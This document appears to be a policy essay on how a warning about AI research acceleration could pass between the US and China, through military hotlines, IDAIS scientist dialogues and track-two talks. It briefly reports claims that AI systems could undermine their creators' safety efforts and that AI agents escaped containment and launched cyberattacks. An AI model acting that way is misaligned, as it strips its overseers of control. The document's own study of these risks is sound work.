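On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said it was for spying, and Beijing said it was for weather research. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Austin and Defense Minister Wei Fenghe, and Beijing refused the same day, according to The Vibes' *China refused call with Pentagon chief on day of balloon downing* (2023). American officials had thought the link was for exactly this kind of event. Five days later, the Chinese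 defense ministry said it had refused because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

On July 17, 2024, Beijing suspended arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The suspension did not extend to the AI talks or to negotiations over the sentence on nuclear weapons agreed in Lima, both of which Beijing counted as AI rather than arms control. Military contacts were not protected in this way. Three days after Lima, Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, reported that China's defense minister had refused to meet his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin.

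After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused Clinton's calls for several days. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded a US surveillance ship. Kristen Gunness, then a Pentagon adviser, recalls that when the US called, "No one answered. It just rang." Officials did not talk until about 24 hours later. In 2016, a Chinese ship took an American underwater drone, and neither side seems to have used the defense link.

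The exception came in the fall of 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the election. Milley used the defense link to assure his counterpart that this would not happen.

A hotline worked in one of the seven military crises (1999, 2001, 2009, 2016, 2020, 2022 and 2023). This record probably makes the hotlines look worse than they are, since successful calls rarely make the news. It is also unclear whether Washington tried a hotline in 2001 or 2016, so those two crises provide little evidence of how Beijing would have responded.

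### Why nobody picks up

American officials mostly think that Beijing treats contact as a reward. Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, told senators days after the Chinese balloon incident that China opened and shut channels to show pleasure or displeasure. David Sedney, who negotiated the defense link, had seen something similar from the start. Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked Americans who called with holiday greetings, but when the subject was sensitive they said they would check with their leaders, and nothing happened. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in *U.S. China Security and Foreign Affairs* (2023) that Beijing eased tensions selectively to protect its access to American markets and technology, while refusing to restore the crisis channels.

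One Chinese objection is that hotlines make dangerous conduct safer and so encourage it. The title of Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* refers to this view. On this view, American pilots will fly close to the Chinese coast more often if they know a phone call will contain the fallout from any collision, and Beijing wants those flights to stop. In 2021, after reports that Austin wanted to talk to a senior Chinese general, a defense ministry spokesperson said that Washington should not ask for a hotline while adding to its forces in the region, according to Carnegie Endowment (2021). The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* reported that Chinese sources close to the government made the same argument after the balloon incident.

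The argument is coherent, but it holds only if the lack of a working line deters the Americans. The flights and patrols have continued for 25 years since the EP-3 collision, even while the lines hardly ever worked, so I would not expect a better line to change their number much.

Chinese officials also cannot answer until the leadership has decided what to say, and consultation can take days. Freeman and McFarland describe a system in which decisions come from the top and a junior officer who talked to foreigners on his own initiative could be accused of foreign influence. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The Christian Science Monitor that the impulse in the Chinese system is to avoid blame and avoid delivering bad news.

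Two Chinese scholars add reasons that have more to do with power. Hu Bo of Peking University thinks China, as the weaker military, cannot risk being as open as the United States. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says Beijing values its ability to retaliate and a high level of secrecy more than reassurance.

The length of each silence helps to separate these explanations. Slow consultation fits 2001 and 2009, when officials talked within about a day. It cannot explain a 17-month suspension, or a same-day refusal followed by a public complaint about atmosphere. Those look like displeasure or an attempt to punish the Americans, and the evidence does not clearly show which.

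Displeasure doesn't easily explain 2020, however. Relations were dreadful that year, after China expelled American journalists and the United States closed the Chinese consulate in Houston, yet the call went through. The difference was that Beijing was frightened and wanted to know what Washington intended. In 2023 it had nothing to learn from Austin, because the United States had already shot down the balloon. My best guess from a handful of cases is that Beijing takes a call when it needs information more than it needs to protest.

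### The line to Moscow

American expectations of a hotline come largely from the Cold War. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow signed an agreement in June 1963 to set up a hotline, which opened that August. They used it dozens of times, and in 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises".

| | Washington–Moscow line, 1963 | US–China defense link, 2008 |
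|---|---|---|
| Medium | Written text, by teletype | Encrypted telephone, with video since 2015 |
| To start | The sender types the message | The caller asks in writing for a call |
| At the other end | Translators on duty day and night | Staff who refer the request upward |
| Tests | Every hour | Test calls, which Chinese staff answered |
| Promise to pass messages on | Prompt delivery to the head of government | None, since the rules are voluntary |

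The last row matters most here. The Soviet government had already decided that a hotline message deserved the leader's attention, so the duty officer did not have to make that judgment. Because the message was text, nobody had to improvise a reply to a foreigner. Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks whom Freeman and McFarland cite, has proposed a text-only line between Washington and Beijing for the same reason. His version would let a junior official acknowledge a message without formally answering it.

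Equipment is only part of the explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal arsenals and each feared a surprise attack, so they had a strong reason to read each other's messages. Beijing has not seen its position that way, and a teletype in 2001 might have printed an American message that nobody there was allowed to answer.

### The promise of September 2026

At the Washington summit, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The promise was not entirely new, since Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth had announced new military channels with China in November 2025.

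U.S. and Chinese officials met in Washington on November 2 and 3 to work on crisis communications. Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official responsible for China policy, led the U.S. side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese side. They discussed additional channels and quicker ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Pentagon calls this working group annual, but it has missed some years. The group dates from 2020, and Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) counts the November meeting as its fourth.

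Neither account mentions a finished memorandum. On November 15 the Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the two sides hoped to reach agreement before the Shenzhen summit but that disputes inside the American administration were slowing them down. There is no public record of a signing since.

Other contacts are in better shape. At a Chinese military reception in July, a Pentagon official said the two sides were repairing "a once-broken military-to-military channel", according to the U.S. Department of War. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), naval officers met in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen. They reviewed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air and agreed on topics for 2027.

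Freeman and McFarland point out that Beijing has often negotiated new crisis arrangements to mend relations after a period of tension, then declined to use them in the next crisis. Pacific Forum (2023) likewise concluded that efforts to put such arrangements in place had largely failed. I would therefore not read too much into these arrangements, including the AI incident channel.

### What carries over to an acceleration warning

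Slow replies matter much less for a warning of AI acceleration. A silence of 12 or 24 hours was dangerous in 2001 because China was holding an American crew and neither government knew what the other would do next. The specimen warning allows 72 hours. On paper, even the defense link would be fast enough, since a written reply is due within 24 hours and a call within 48 under its rules.

A refusal or a suspension would still keep a warning from getting through. The military policy talks were closed for 17 of the 83 months between January 2020 and early December 2026, or about a fifth of the time. A laboratory could make a breakthrough at any time, including when relations are tense. The warning itself would not be a provocation like a balloon or a visit to Taiwan, but it could easily come in the same week as one.

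The seat belt argument applies here in a different form. An American company doesn't need a hotline to be willing to speed up AI research, so the warning would hardly encourage it to go faster. But a suspicious official in Beijing could see the warning as a way to make the acceleration seem acceptable, because if China objected later, Washington could say it had given notice.

Because Chinese officials tend to wait for the leadership, it would be better to ask them to confirm receipt of the specimen warning within 72 hours and to name an official to ask questions within, say, two weeks. A duty officer might be able to confirm receipt, particularly on a text line like Ruhl's. Naming the official means deciding who speaks for China on advanced AI, and that decision would have to go to the top. If both requests share one deadline, the receipt may have to wait for the name.

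The defense link is also the wrong place to send a warning of AI acceleration, because a caller has to state the reason for the call in the written proposal. "AI research" would puzzle defense ministry staff or lead them to think the laboratory was working on weapons, and a vaguer reason would not prompt them to hurry.

Milley's 2020 call suggests that Chinese officials would listen best if they were already worried. Rumors about the laboratory would give them a reason to pick up, but they would have much less reason if the warning were the first they had heard of it, which is when it would be most useful. Milley knew what to say because unofficial contacts had told the Pentagon what the Chinese were afraid of.

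Beijing has also had trouble getting a warning believed. The United States had no embassy in Beijing in October 1950, so Premier Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line dividing the two Koreas. The warning reached Washington quickly, but officials there took it for a bluff, partly because they distrusted the ambassador. The Americans crossed, and within weeks they were fighting the Chinese army. Freeman and McFarland note that Washington never asked Beijing whether it should take the warning seriously.

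## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western researchers meet for a few days, agree on a statement about extreme AI risks and present it to policymakers. Governments don't have to act on these statements. The researchers have met five times since October 2023. In March 2024, they called for limits on self-improving AI, two months before US and Chinese diplomats first met in Geneva to discuss AI.

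### Founders, staff and money

Four scientists convened the first meeting, according to IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, have won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. The other two are Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua.

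The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit that Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded, runs the meetings. It began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, and had become independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on its board in a personal capacity.

The forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Its known grants total about $2.1 million. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* lists $500,000 for IDAIS in 2024 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Good Ventures reports two grants totaling $1,167,513 from Open Philanthropy, and Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $450,000 for 2025 and 2026. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, so the funding has some indirect connection to the industry.

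None of these donors is Chinese, but the Beijing Academy of AI hosted IDAIS in 2024, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory hosted it in 2025. An official in Beijing could still dismiss IDAIS as an American-funded project, but that would also mean dismissing some of China's leading AI institutions.

### How a meeting produces a statement

In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists spent the first day discussing research and possible regulation, and agreed on a text. The next day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. In Venice that September, they spent the first half of the event on the statement, then presented it to policy experts, including former heads of state, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In London in April 2026, the participants drafted and signed their statement within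 three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). When dozens of people must agree on a text by the end of a short meeting, it tends to be general.

The table shows which meetings six of the best-known participants attended, according to public accounts. It draws on the organizers' list, Tsinghua's report on London, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing AI safety group whose head signed the Shanghai statement. "Not named" means only that these accounts do not mention the person.

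| Participant | Ditchley, 2023 | Beijing, 2024 | Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 | London, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Andrew Yao | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed | Signed | Attended | Signed |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not named | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Not named | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not named |
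| Xue Lan | Not named | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not named |

Hinton, of the University of Toronto, won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Xue Lan is a public policy scholar at Tsinghua. Concordia AI describes Hinton's 2025 trip to Shanghai as apparently his first visit to China, so he probably did not travel to the Beijing meeting.

### From Ditchley to London

The first group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on October 31, 2023, the day before Britain opened its AI Safety Summit. They warned that future systems might escape human control and asked the leading AI nations to "rein in reckless competition", according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from CHAI, Russell's research center at Berkeley. They also wanted governments to set up an international coordination process.

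The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed in Beijing, was more specific. It proposed five things that no AI system should do or be able to do: copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks, or consistently deceive its makers about any of these. It also called for governments to register models and training runs above a certain size or ability. Developers would have to prove that their systems would not cross the lines, and would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

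In Venice the signatories called AI safety a "global public good" and asked states to keep work on it separate from their competition over AI capabilities. They proposed emergency preparedness agreements between states, safety guarantees that outsiders could audit, and research on how to check other countries' claims.

At the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, participants described the danger as present, writing that some AI systems could already undermine their creators' safety efforts and had shown a tendency to do so. They again asked for red lines, this time ones that an international body could help verify.

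The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London on April 17–19, 2026, and focused on AI-enabled attacks by criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the group's statement in English and Chinese. The signatories said that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate, and asked the leading AI countries to share signs of AI-enabled cyber threats. They mentioned loss of control only as a future risk and did not discuss AI that speeds up AI research.

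The London statement contains a forecast that people can check. The signatories expected groups with very little capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, or by April 2027. If they are right, officials will have a better reason than the signatories' fame to believe them next time.

### Testing for self-improvement

The Beijing statement's red line on self-improvement comes closer to an acceleration warning than anything else in the five statements. The signatories wanted no system to be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". They counted building a new system of similar or greater ability as improvement. They also asked researchers to make the red lines measurable before there was a serious risk of crossing them.

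Because the line concerns ability, a system could cross it even if its makers never let it use that ability. Laboratories would have to test for the ability directly. Epoch AI's experiment, in which agents tried to match a human-written training technique, is a possible model. Governments would have to choose a passing score and use several techniques, since any one might be unusually easy. They would also need to keep adding new techniques, because a model trained after a paper appeared may have learned the answer from it.

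"Approval and assistance" are harder to measure. A researcher who approves a list of a hundred experiments every morning without reading it has given approval, and one who restarts a crashed machine has given assistance. OpenAI's agents still often need human help with longer tasks, so they would probably be permitted. The laboratory in the specimen warning could be permitted too, with its researchers supervising every step.

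Suppose two laboratories each used to need twelve months and 20,000 hours of human work for a research program. Laboratory A now needs three months and 8,000 hours. Laboratory B needs eleven months and 500 hours, because its agents do nearly everything but must still wait for chips. Laboratory B is far closer to the Beijing red line, so a government that watched only for that line would warn its rival about Laboratory B and miss the fourfold speedup at Laboratory A.

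The test would be useful for a warning only if it recorded elapsed time as well as human hours. The registration scheme from Beijing would not supply these figures, since a government could know the size of every training run in the country without knowing how long the research between runs was taking.

Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more than the other hosts to turn such red lines into tests. In July 2025 it published a risk framework, written with Concordia AI, that includes red lines and early warning indicators for "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D". A technical report then evaluated 18 advanced models against the framework. Like the Beijing statement, the framework focuses on research that escapes human control, so Laboratory A might again go unnoticed.

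### What an emergency agreement would need

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), signed in Venice, proposed that national AI safety authorities commit to registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires and preparing contingency plans. An international body would bring these authorities together. The statement also proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be approaching a red line.

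These are most of the parts of a warning system, but the signatories did not specify what score would count as crossing a threshold, how soon a developer would have to report it, or whether one country's authority would then have to tell another's. Their safety requirements also apply mainly to models that a developer wants to train further or deploy, so they might not cover a model used only for internal research.

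A hypothetical clause could supply the missing parts. A developer would notify its national authority within seven days if its agents, working alone, achieved at least half the gain from human-written techniques in ten out of twenty trials. The authority would then examine the developer's records. If research programs were taking less than half as long as before with the same computing power, the authority would inform its foreign counterpart within 72 hours.

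Both countries could run the trials on their own models, using the same materials, without revealing anything about their methods. However, only the laboratory has the records, and Laboratory A might never trigger the tripwire because its researchers work alongside its agents. The authority would therefore need to check research times every few months regardless of the trial results, and few companies would welcome that.

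The receiving government would also want proof. The Venice signatories asked for research on audits, software records and features built into chips that might one day let states check each other's claims. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting, who writes for a Tsinghua security center, argues that scientists can work out what to test, what evidence to require, and how outsiders could check it without seeing model weights or trade secrets. She also calls it naive to expect verification to remove politics entirely. The specimen warning lacks evidence of this kind, which the sender could share without revealing those secrets.

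### Who hears the statements

Chinese officials have heard the signatories in person at least twice. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organizers' own account, describes the officials in Beijing as enthusiastic. In Shanghai the scientists presented their statement to senior officials and technology executives. The organizers did not name the officials on either occasion.

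According to Concordia AI, Hinton met two officials during the same trip to Shanghai. He and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's Communist Party secretary, who sits on the 24-member Politburo. Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. The official accounts do not reveal which AI risks they discussed, so these meetings are evidence of access but not of agreement.

Some signatories also advise governments or have served in them. Xue Lan has chaired the Chinese science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, and Fu Ying, who signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, is a former vice foreign minister. Bengio chairs the scientific report *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), for which 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. On September 23, 2026, he told the UN Security Council that AI agents had escaped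 containment and launched cyberattacks (Bengio, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

The network's access in Washington looks much weaker. None of the five meetings took place in the United States, and the organizers do not report presenting a statement to serving American officials. The American signatories include Ed Felten, who was a deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge who runs the Carnegie Endowment. The network is therefore better placed to help get a warning to Beijing than to help get one from Beijing to Washington.

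### Where the words went

Zhang Ya-Qin, a founder of the series, said in 2024 that many governments, "including China", had used IDAIS statements as a reference for policy. He did not name a document.

The official Chinese texts offer little evidence that the dialogues influenced Chinese policy. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), published four months after the dialogues' Beijing meeting, opens with a call for safety, reliability, controllability and fairness, terms Beijing was already using. In its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, traces its work to the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi announced that initiative on October 18, 2023, 13 days before the scientists met at Ditchley, and it already called for AI to remain under human control. Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent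 Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* nonetheless credits the signatories of the dialogues' Shanghai statement with the first global call for human control of AI.

A closer match came in July 2026, when Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns on extreme AI risk, collected his remarks in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from the conference where he spoke, uses similar language. The Venice signatories had wanted much the same things. But Chinese officials have long used "early warning" and "emergency response" for floods and epidemics, so the overlap is weak evidence that they borrowed the words from the signatories.

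Influence on people and institutions outside government is easier to show. World Economic Forum (2025), an article on red lines, mentions the Beijing statement, although its examples include unauthorized copying and leave out self-improvement. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites Zhang's call for research to define red lines. Scientists from Shanghai AI Laboratory signed the statements in Venice and Shanghai, and the lab's framework has both red lines and warning indicators. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, proposed yellow and red lines in July 2024, after the Beijing meeting but two months before the one in Venice. The lab's red lines may have come from IDAIS, but the idea of an earlier warning line probably did not come from the Venice text.

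Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes the best case that the dialogues have a slower kind of influence. It regards the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association as a victory for Chinese policy experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks, and as a sign that ideas from abroad can spread through China's system. On this account, the meetings matter because Xue Lan and others go home and argue with officials for years. Carnegie is not neutral, since its president signed the Venice statement, but its explanation is plausible.

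The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in 2026 resembles the incident reporting that the Venice signatories wanted two years earlier. There is no evidence of a connection, and airlines and nuclear plants were reporting incidents long before either. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) found experts hopeful about cooperation on shared vulnerabilities such as cybersecurity, the subject the London group had chosen in April.

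### Objections to relying on scientists

People who attend IDAIS already worry about extreme risks, but their governments may not. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that before the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI governance, governments were the only group to rank helping countries build AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The American speaker at the dialogue emphasized adoption and economic growth. Futurism complained that the Venice signatories were vague about what the risks were and how they might arise.

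This matters because officials discount experts who always sound alarmed. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese officials put the chance of acceleration at 20%. If a panel would endorse a true warning 90% of the time and a false one 60% of the time, its endorsement should raise their estimate only to 27%. If it would endorse a false warning only 15% of the time, its endorsement should raise their estimate to 60%. The signatories could earn a reputation for rarely endorsing false warnings by also publishing cases in which they looked for acceleration and found none, which they have not done so far.

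Chinese participants are also not free to pass on messages. Most of them work for universities or laboratories that depend on the state, and a professor who carried a private message about American AI to a minister would have to explain where he got it. This matters less for a warning going to Beijing, because the professor would have a duty to report the contact, and reporting it would pass the message upward. It is a serious handicap for a warning going the other way, because a Chinese scientist who learned of an acceleration in Shanghai could not safely tell Russell unless someone in authority had approved.

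The Western participants can talk more freely but know less. They hold no office, and the two most famous, Bengio and Hinton, work in Canada. Bengio can address the Security Council, but no American company or agency is obliged to tell him what its models can do.

Working lab staff could fill that gap, but few take part. The organizers' page profiles 47 people, nearly all signatories of the first three statements, and lists only five as employees of AI developers or AI safety firms. Four work in China, and the fifth is Sam Bowman of the American company Anthropic, who signed in Venice. The Shanghai signatories later included Dan Hendrycks, who advises Elon Musk's company xAI, and a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun.

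Laboratory staff have organized on this subject without IDAIS. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. They know far more about acceleration than the IDAIS professors do, but they are bound by confidentiality agreements, which is one reason to keep independent scientists involved. The two groups have some contact. Concordia AI staff visited OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026 to brief its employees, according to Maxwell's *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (2026).

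### The scientists as messengers

The five meetings have lasted about two weeks in total over three years, so a warning would almost certainly have to be passed on by telephone. An American official with the specimen warning could call Russell on Saturday, and Russell could call Yao. They have known each other through IDAIS since 2023, and Yao would probably believe Russell was telling the truth about the call. By Sunday Yao might have reached a vice minister.

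The vice minister would ask why the United States government had gone through a professor in Berkeley when Bessent can talk to He Lifeng directly. Russell could not answer questions about the laboratory, because he would know only what the official had read to him. Yao could not confirm receipt on China's behalf or name the official who would ask questions. Washington could also later deny sending the message.

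Secrecy would be a further problem, because the official would be giving sensitive information about an American company to someone who might have no clearance, and asking him to repeat it to a foreign citizen. Several of the best-known participants also favor publishing such information. Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that in October 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined more than 400 others in asking for an international body that would record AI containment failures and eventually make them public.

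### The scientists as readers

The same people would be much more useful after the warning had arrived by another route. He Lifeng's staff would need someone who could judge a claimed fourfold speed-up, and as a vice-premier he could reach Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen. Within hours, they could clear up any confusion over "SI" and draft technical questions for Washington. Zhou's laboratory could start similar experiments on Chinese models, though the results would probably take weeks.

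IDAIS staff and signatories also have practice working through terms in both English and Chinese, which has caused the diplomats trouble. They have had to do this for terms like "early-warning threshold" because IDAIS publishes each statement in both languages. A Chinese reader unsure about "moderate confidence" could ask a Western colleague what American officials mean by it without saying why he was asking.

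The network's Chinese company members would understand the claim best, but consulting them would be awkward. Tang Jie, who signed the Venice statement, is chief scientist at Zhipu, which the US Commerce Department put on its trade blacklist in January 2025. Washington is unlikely to want to share its warning with him, and he would have an obvious interest in concluding that China needed more chips. Professors have fewer such interests, but most have never run a large training program.

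The Safe AI Forum could prepare for this before any warning exists. Its delegation discussed AI safety with Yao and others at Tsinghua in March 2026, so contact continues between the main meetings. At the next main meeting, participants could agree on a short bilingual list of the evidence they would want to see before believing that AI research had sped up sharply. An American drafter could then include any listed items the laboratory was willing to release, and the scientists advising Beijing would already have accepted them as relevant.

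## Other unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a dialogue among policy experts on AI and national security since October 2019, well before the IDAIS scientists first met. In 2023, staff of American AI companies met Chinese experts twice in private. A third group, covering the whole digital economy, met in Beijing in October 2025 and recommended talks between the leading laboratories.

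### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, after a conference session on AI in Beijing in July 2019. She and John Allen, the retired general who ran Brookings, started the dialogue that October. Chris Meserole, who helped set it up, explained why in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants. He had feared that each country would build up military AI because it saw the other doing so, with no channel for either to explain itself.

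Xiao and Zhu (2024) report in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that teams from the two think tanks held two rounds of talks a year even when relations were at their worst, with the in-person rounds in third countries. The think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments, so both governments could follow the talks without being responsible for them. Two private foundations funded the talks.

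Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, has led the American team in recent years. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 people on the Chinese team, including two retired senior colonels from the National Defense University. It also mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

The teams met privately for several years before they published anything. Early on, each wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought the memos were among their most useful work, because a government that believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers has a reason to cut corners. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, wrote crisis scenarios in which nobody could tell which country had caused an accident. At in-person rounds, Chinese and American experts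 played on the same side.

They also compiled a glossary, which has no official force. CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and the experts worked through 25 of them together. Each team published its own definitions, without trying to agree on them, so that readers could see where the two differed. The American definition of "meaningful human control", in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), requires people to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, with enough information to judge whether the action is lawful. A leader who approved a machine's advice in thirty seconds might fail that standard while still meeting the Lima one.

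Both sides have since added terms about AI risk. The Americans define "loss of control" as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, and list self-improvement among the possible causes. This is the closest the glossary comes to acceleration, but the laboratory in the specimen warning has not lost control of anything. The American definition of "catastrophic risk" includes any event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a country's population, so an entry for research acceleration could also include a number.

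The dialogue has grown since Trump returned to office. Over 30 people attended the thirteenth round in Dubai in November 2025, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025). They worked on ways to sort AI risks into tiers and again discussed AI and nuclear weapons, starting from what the presidents had agreed in Lima. More than 40 attended the fourteenth round in Munich in February 2026. They discussed how to prevent a loss of control by aligning AI systems with human intentions, CISS (2026) reports.

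Years of talks have not removed a difference between the two sides over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities across the board. In January 2025, Ryan Hass of Brookings said that the Chinese participants had been more skeptical about AGI. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, said he believed the current technical path would not lead to AGI. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, described a fierce debate within China. The specimen warning does not claim that AGI is near, but a reader who shared Lu's doubts might assume it did and discount the warning.

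### Did the experts' talks lead to the Lima statement?

In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* disclosed that the American and Chinese teams had reached a "common understanding" that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi agreed on almost the same principle seven months later. This is the best case for testing whether unofficial AI talks have changed what the governments say.

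Kahl told the January 2025 audience that the participants were proud the presidents had endorsed the principle, but he did not say that the dialogue had caused the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining magnate whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the talks, went further and traced the agreement to the glossary. The timing makes this doubtful, because the teams published the glossary on August 30, 2024, eleven weeks before Lima, and by Jake Sullivan's account the governments had been negotiating since about November 2023.

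Because the dialogue began before those negotiations, it could still have influenced them. But Washington had committed itself to human control in 2022, so the experts could have made a difference only in Beijing. They had a plausible way to do so, since CISS reported to government departments and its team included former officers. However, Xiao and Zhu, two members of the Chinese team, wrote in April 2024 that official communication on military AI was unlikely, given the coming American election. The governments were already negotiating the sentence by then, so the two either did not know about the negotiations or were being discreet.

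The evidence of influence is therefore weak. It consists of a matching principle, a plausible route from the dialogue to the negotiators, and the participants' pride in the result. It would be much stronger if an official from either government had said that negotiators used the dialogue's reports, but neither Kahl nor Forrest named such an official. It is more plausible that the talks helped in a smaller way, by showing American officials that well-connected Chinese experts could accept the principle before Beijing would say so.

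In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao proposes extending human control to other strategic weapons and suggests that track two experts begin by defining which ones. This may provide a better test of whether expert dialogues influence governments, because if the governments later adopted an unusual definition that the experts had published first, coincidence would be unlikely.

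### The company meetings of 2023

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. Cohere is Canadian, though most accounts called all three companies American. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organization that works mainly on conflicts in the Middle East, led the talks, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. The Chinese experts came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part. Google DeepMind was briefed on the talks but did not attend, according to DailyAI.

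The organizers told White House, British and Chinese officials about the meetings beforehand, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. Participants discussed AI's risks and how to encourage spending on safety research. They hoped eventually to find a scientific way to develop more advanced AI safely. One said that nobody could set international standards for AI safety without an agreement among these groups. The public accounts do not mention AI speeding up AI research.

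These were the only talks described so far that included people from OpenAI, but nobody attended from the Chinese companies that would have to look for the same speed-up in their own laboratories.

There is no public record of the two countries' leading laboratories holding private talks like these since, though they have had looser contact. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* reported that in September 2024, Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu joined Microsoft, Google and Meta in announcing security standards for language models. The same month, employees of Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the IDAIS statement in Venice.

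More recently, the Beijing group Concordia AI has acted as a go-between. It has hosted discussions that Google DeepMind joined, and its staff described Chinese AI research and safety concerns when they visited OpenAI in October 2026. According to Maxwell, American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. These questions suggest that the researchers had little regular contact with engineers at DeepSeek or Alibaba. But other meetings may have gone unreported, since the Geneva meetings stayed secret for about six months.

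### A call for talks between laboratories

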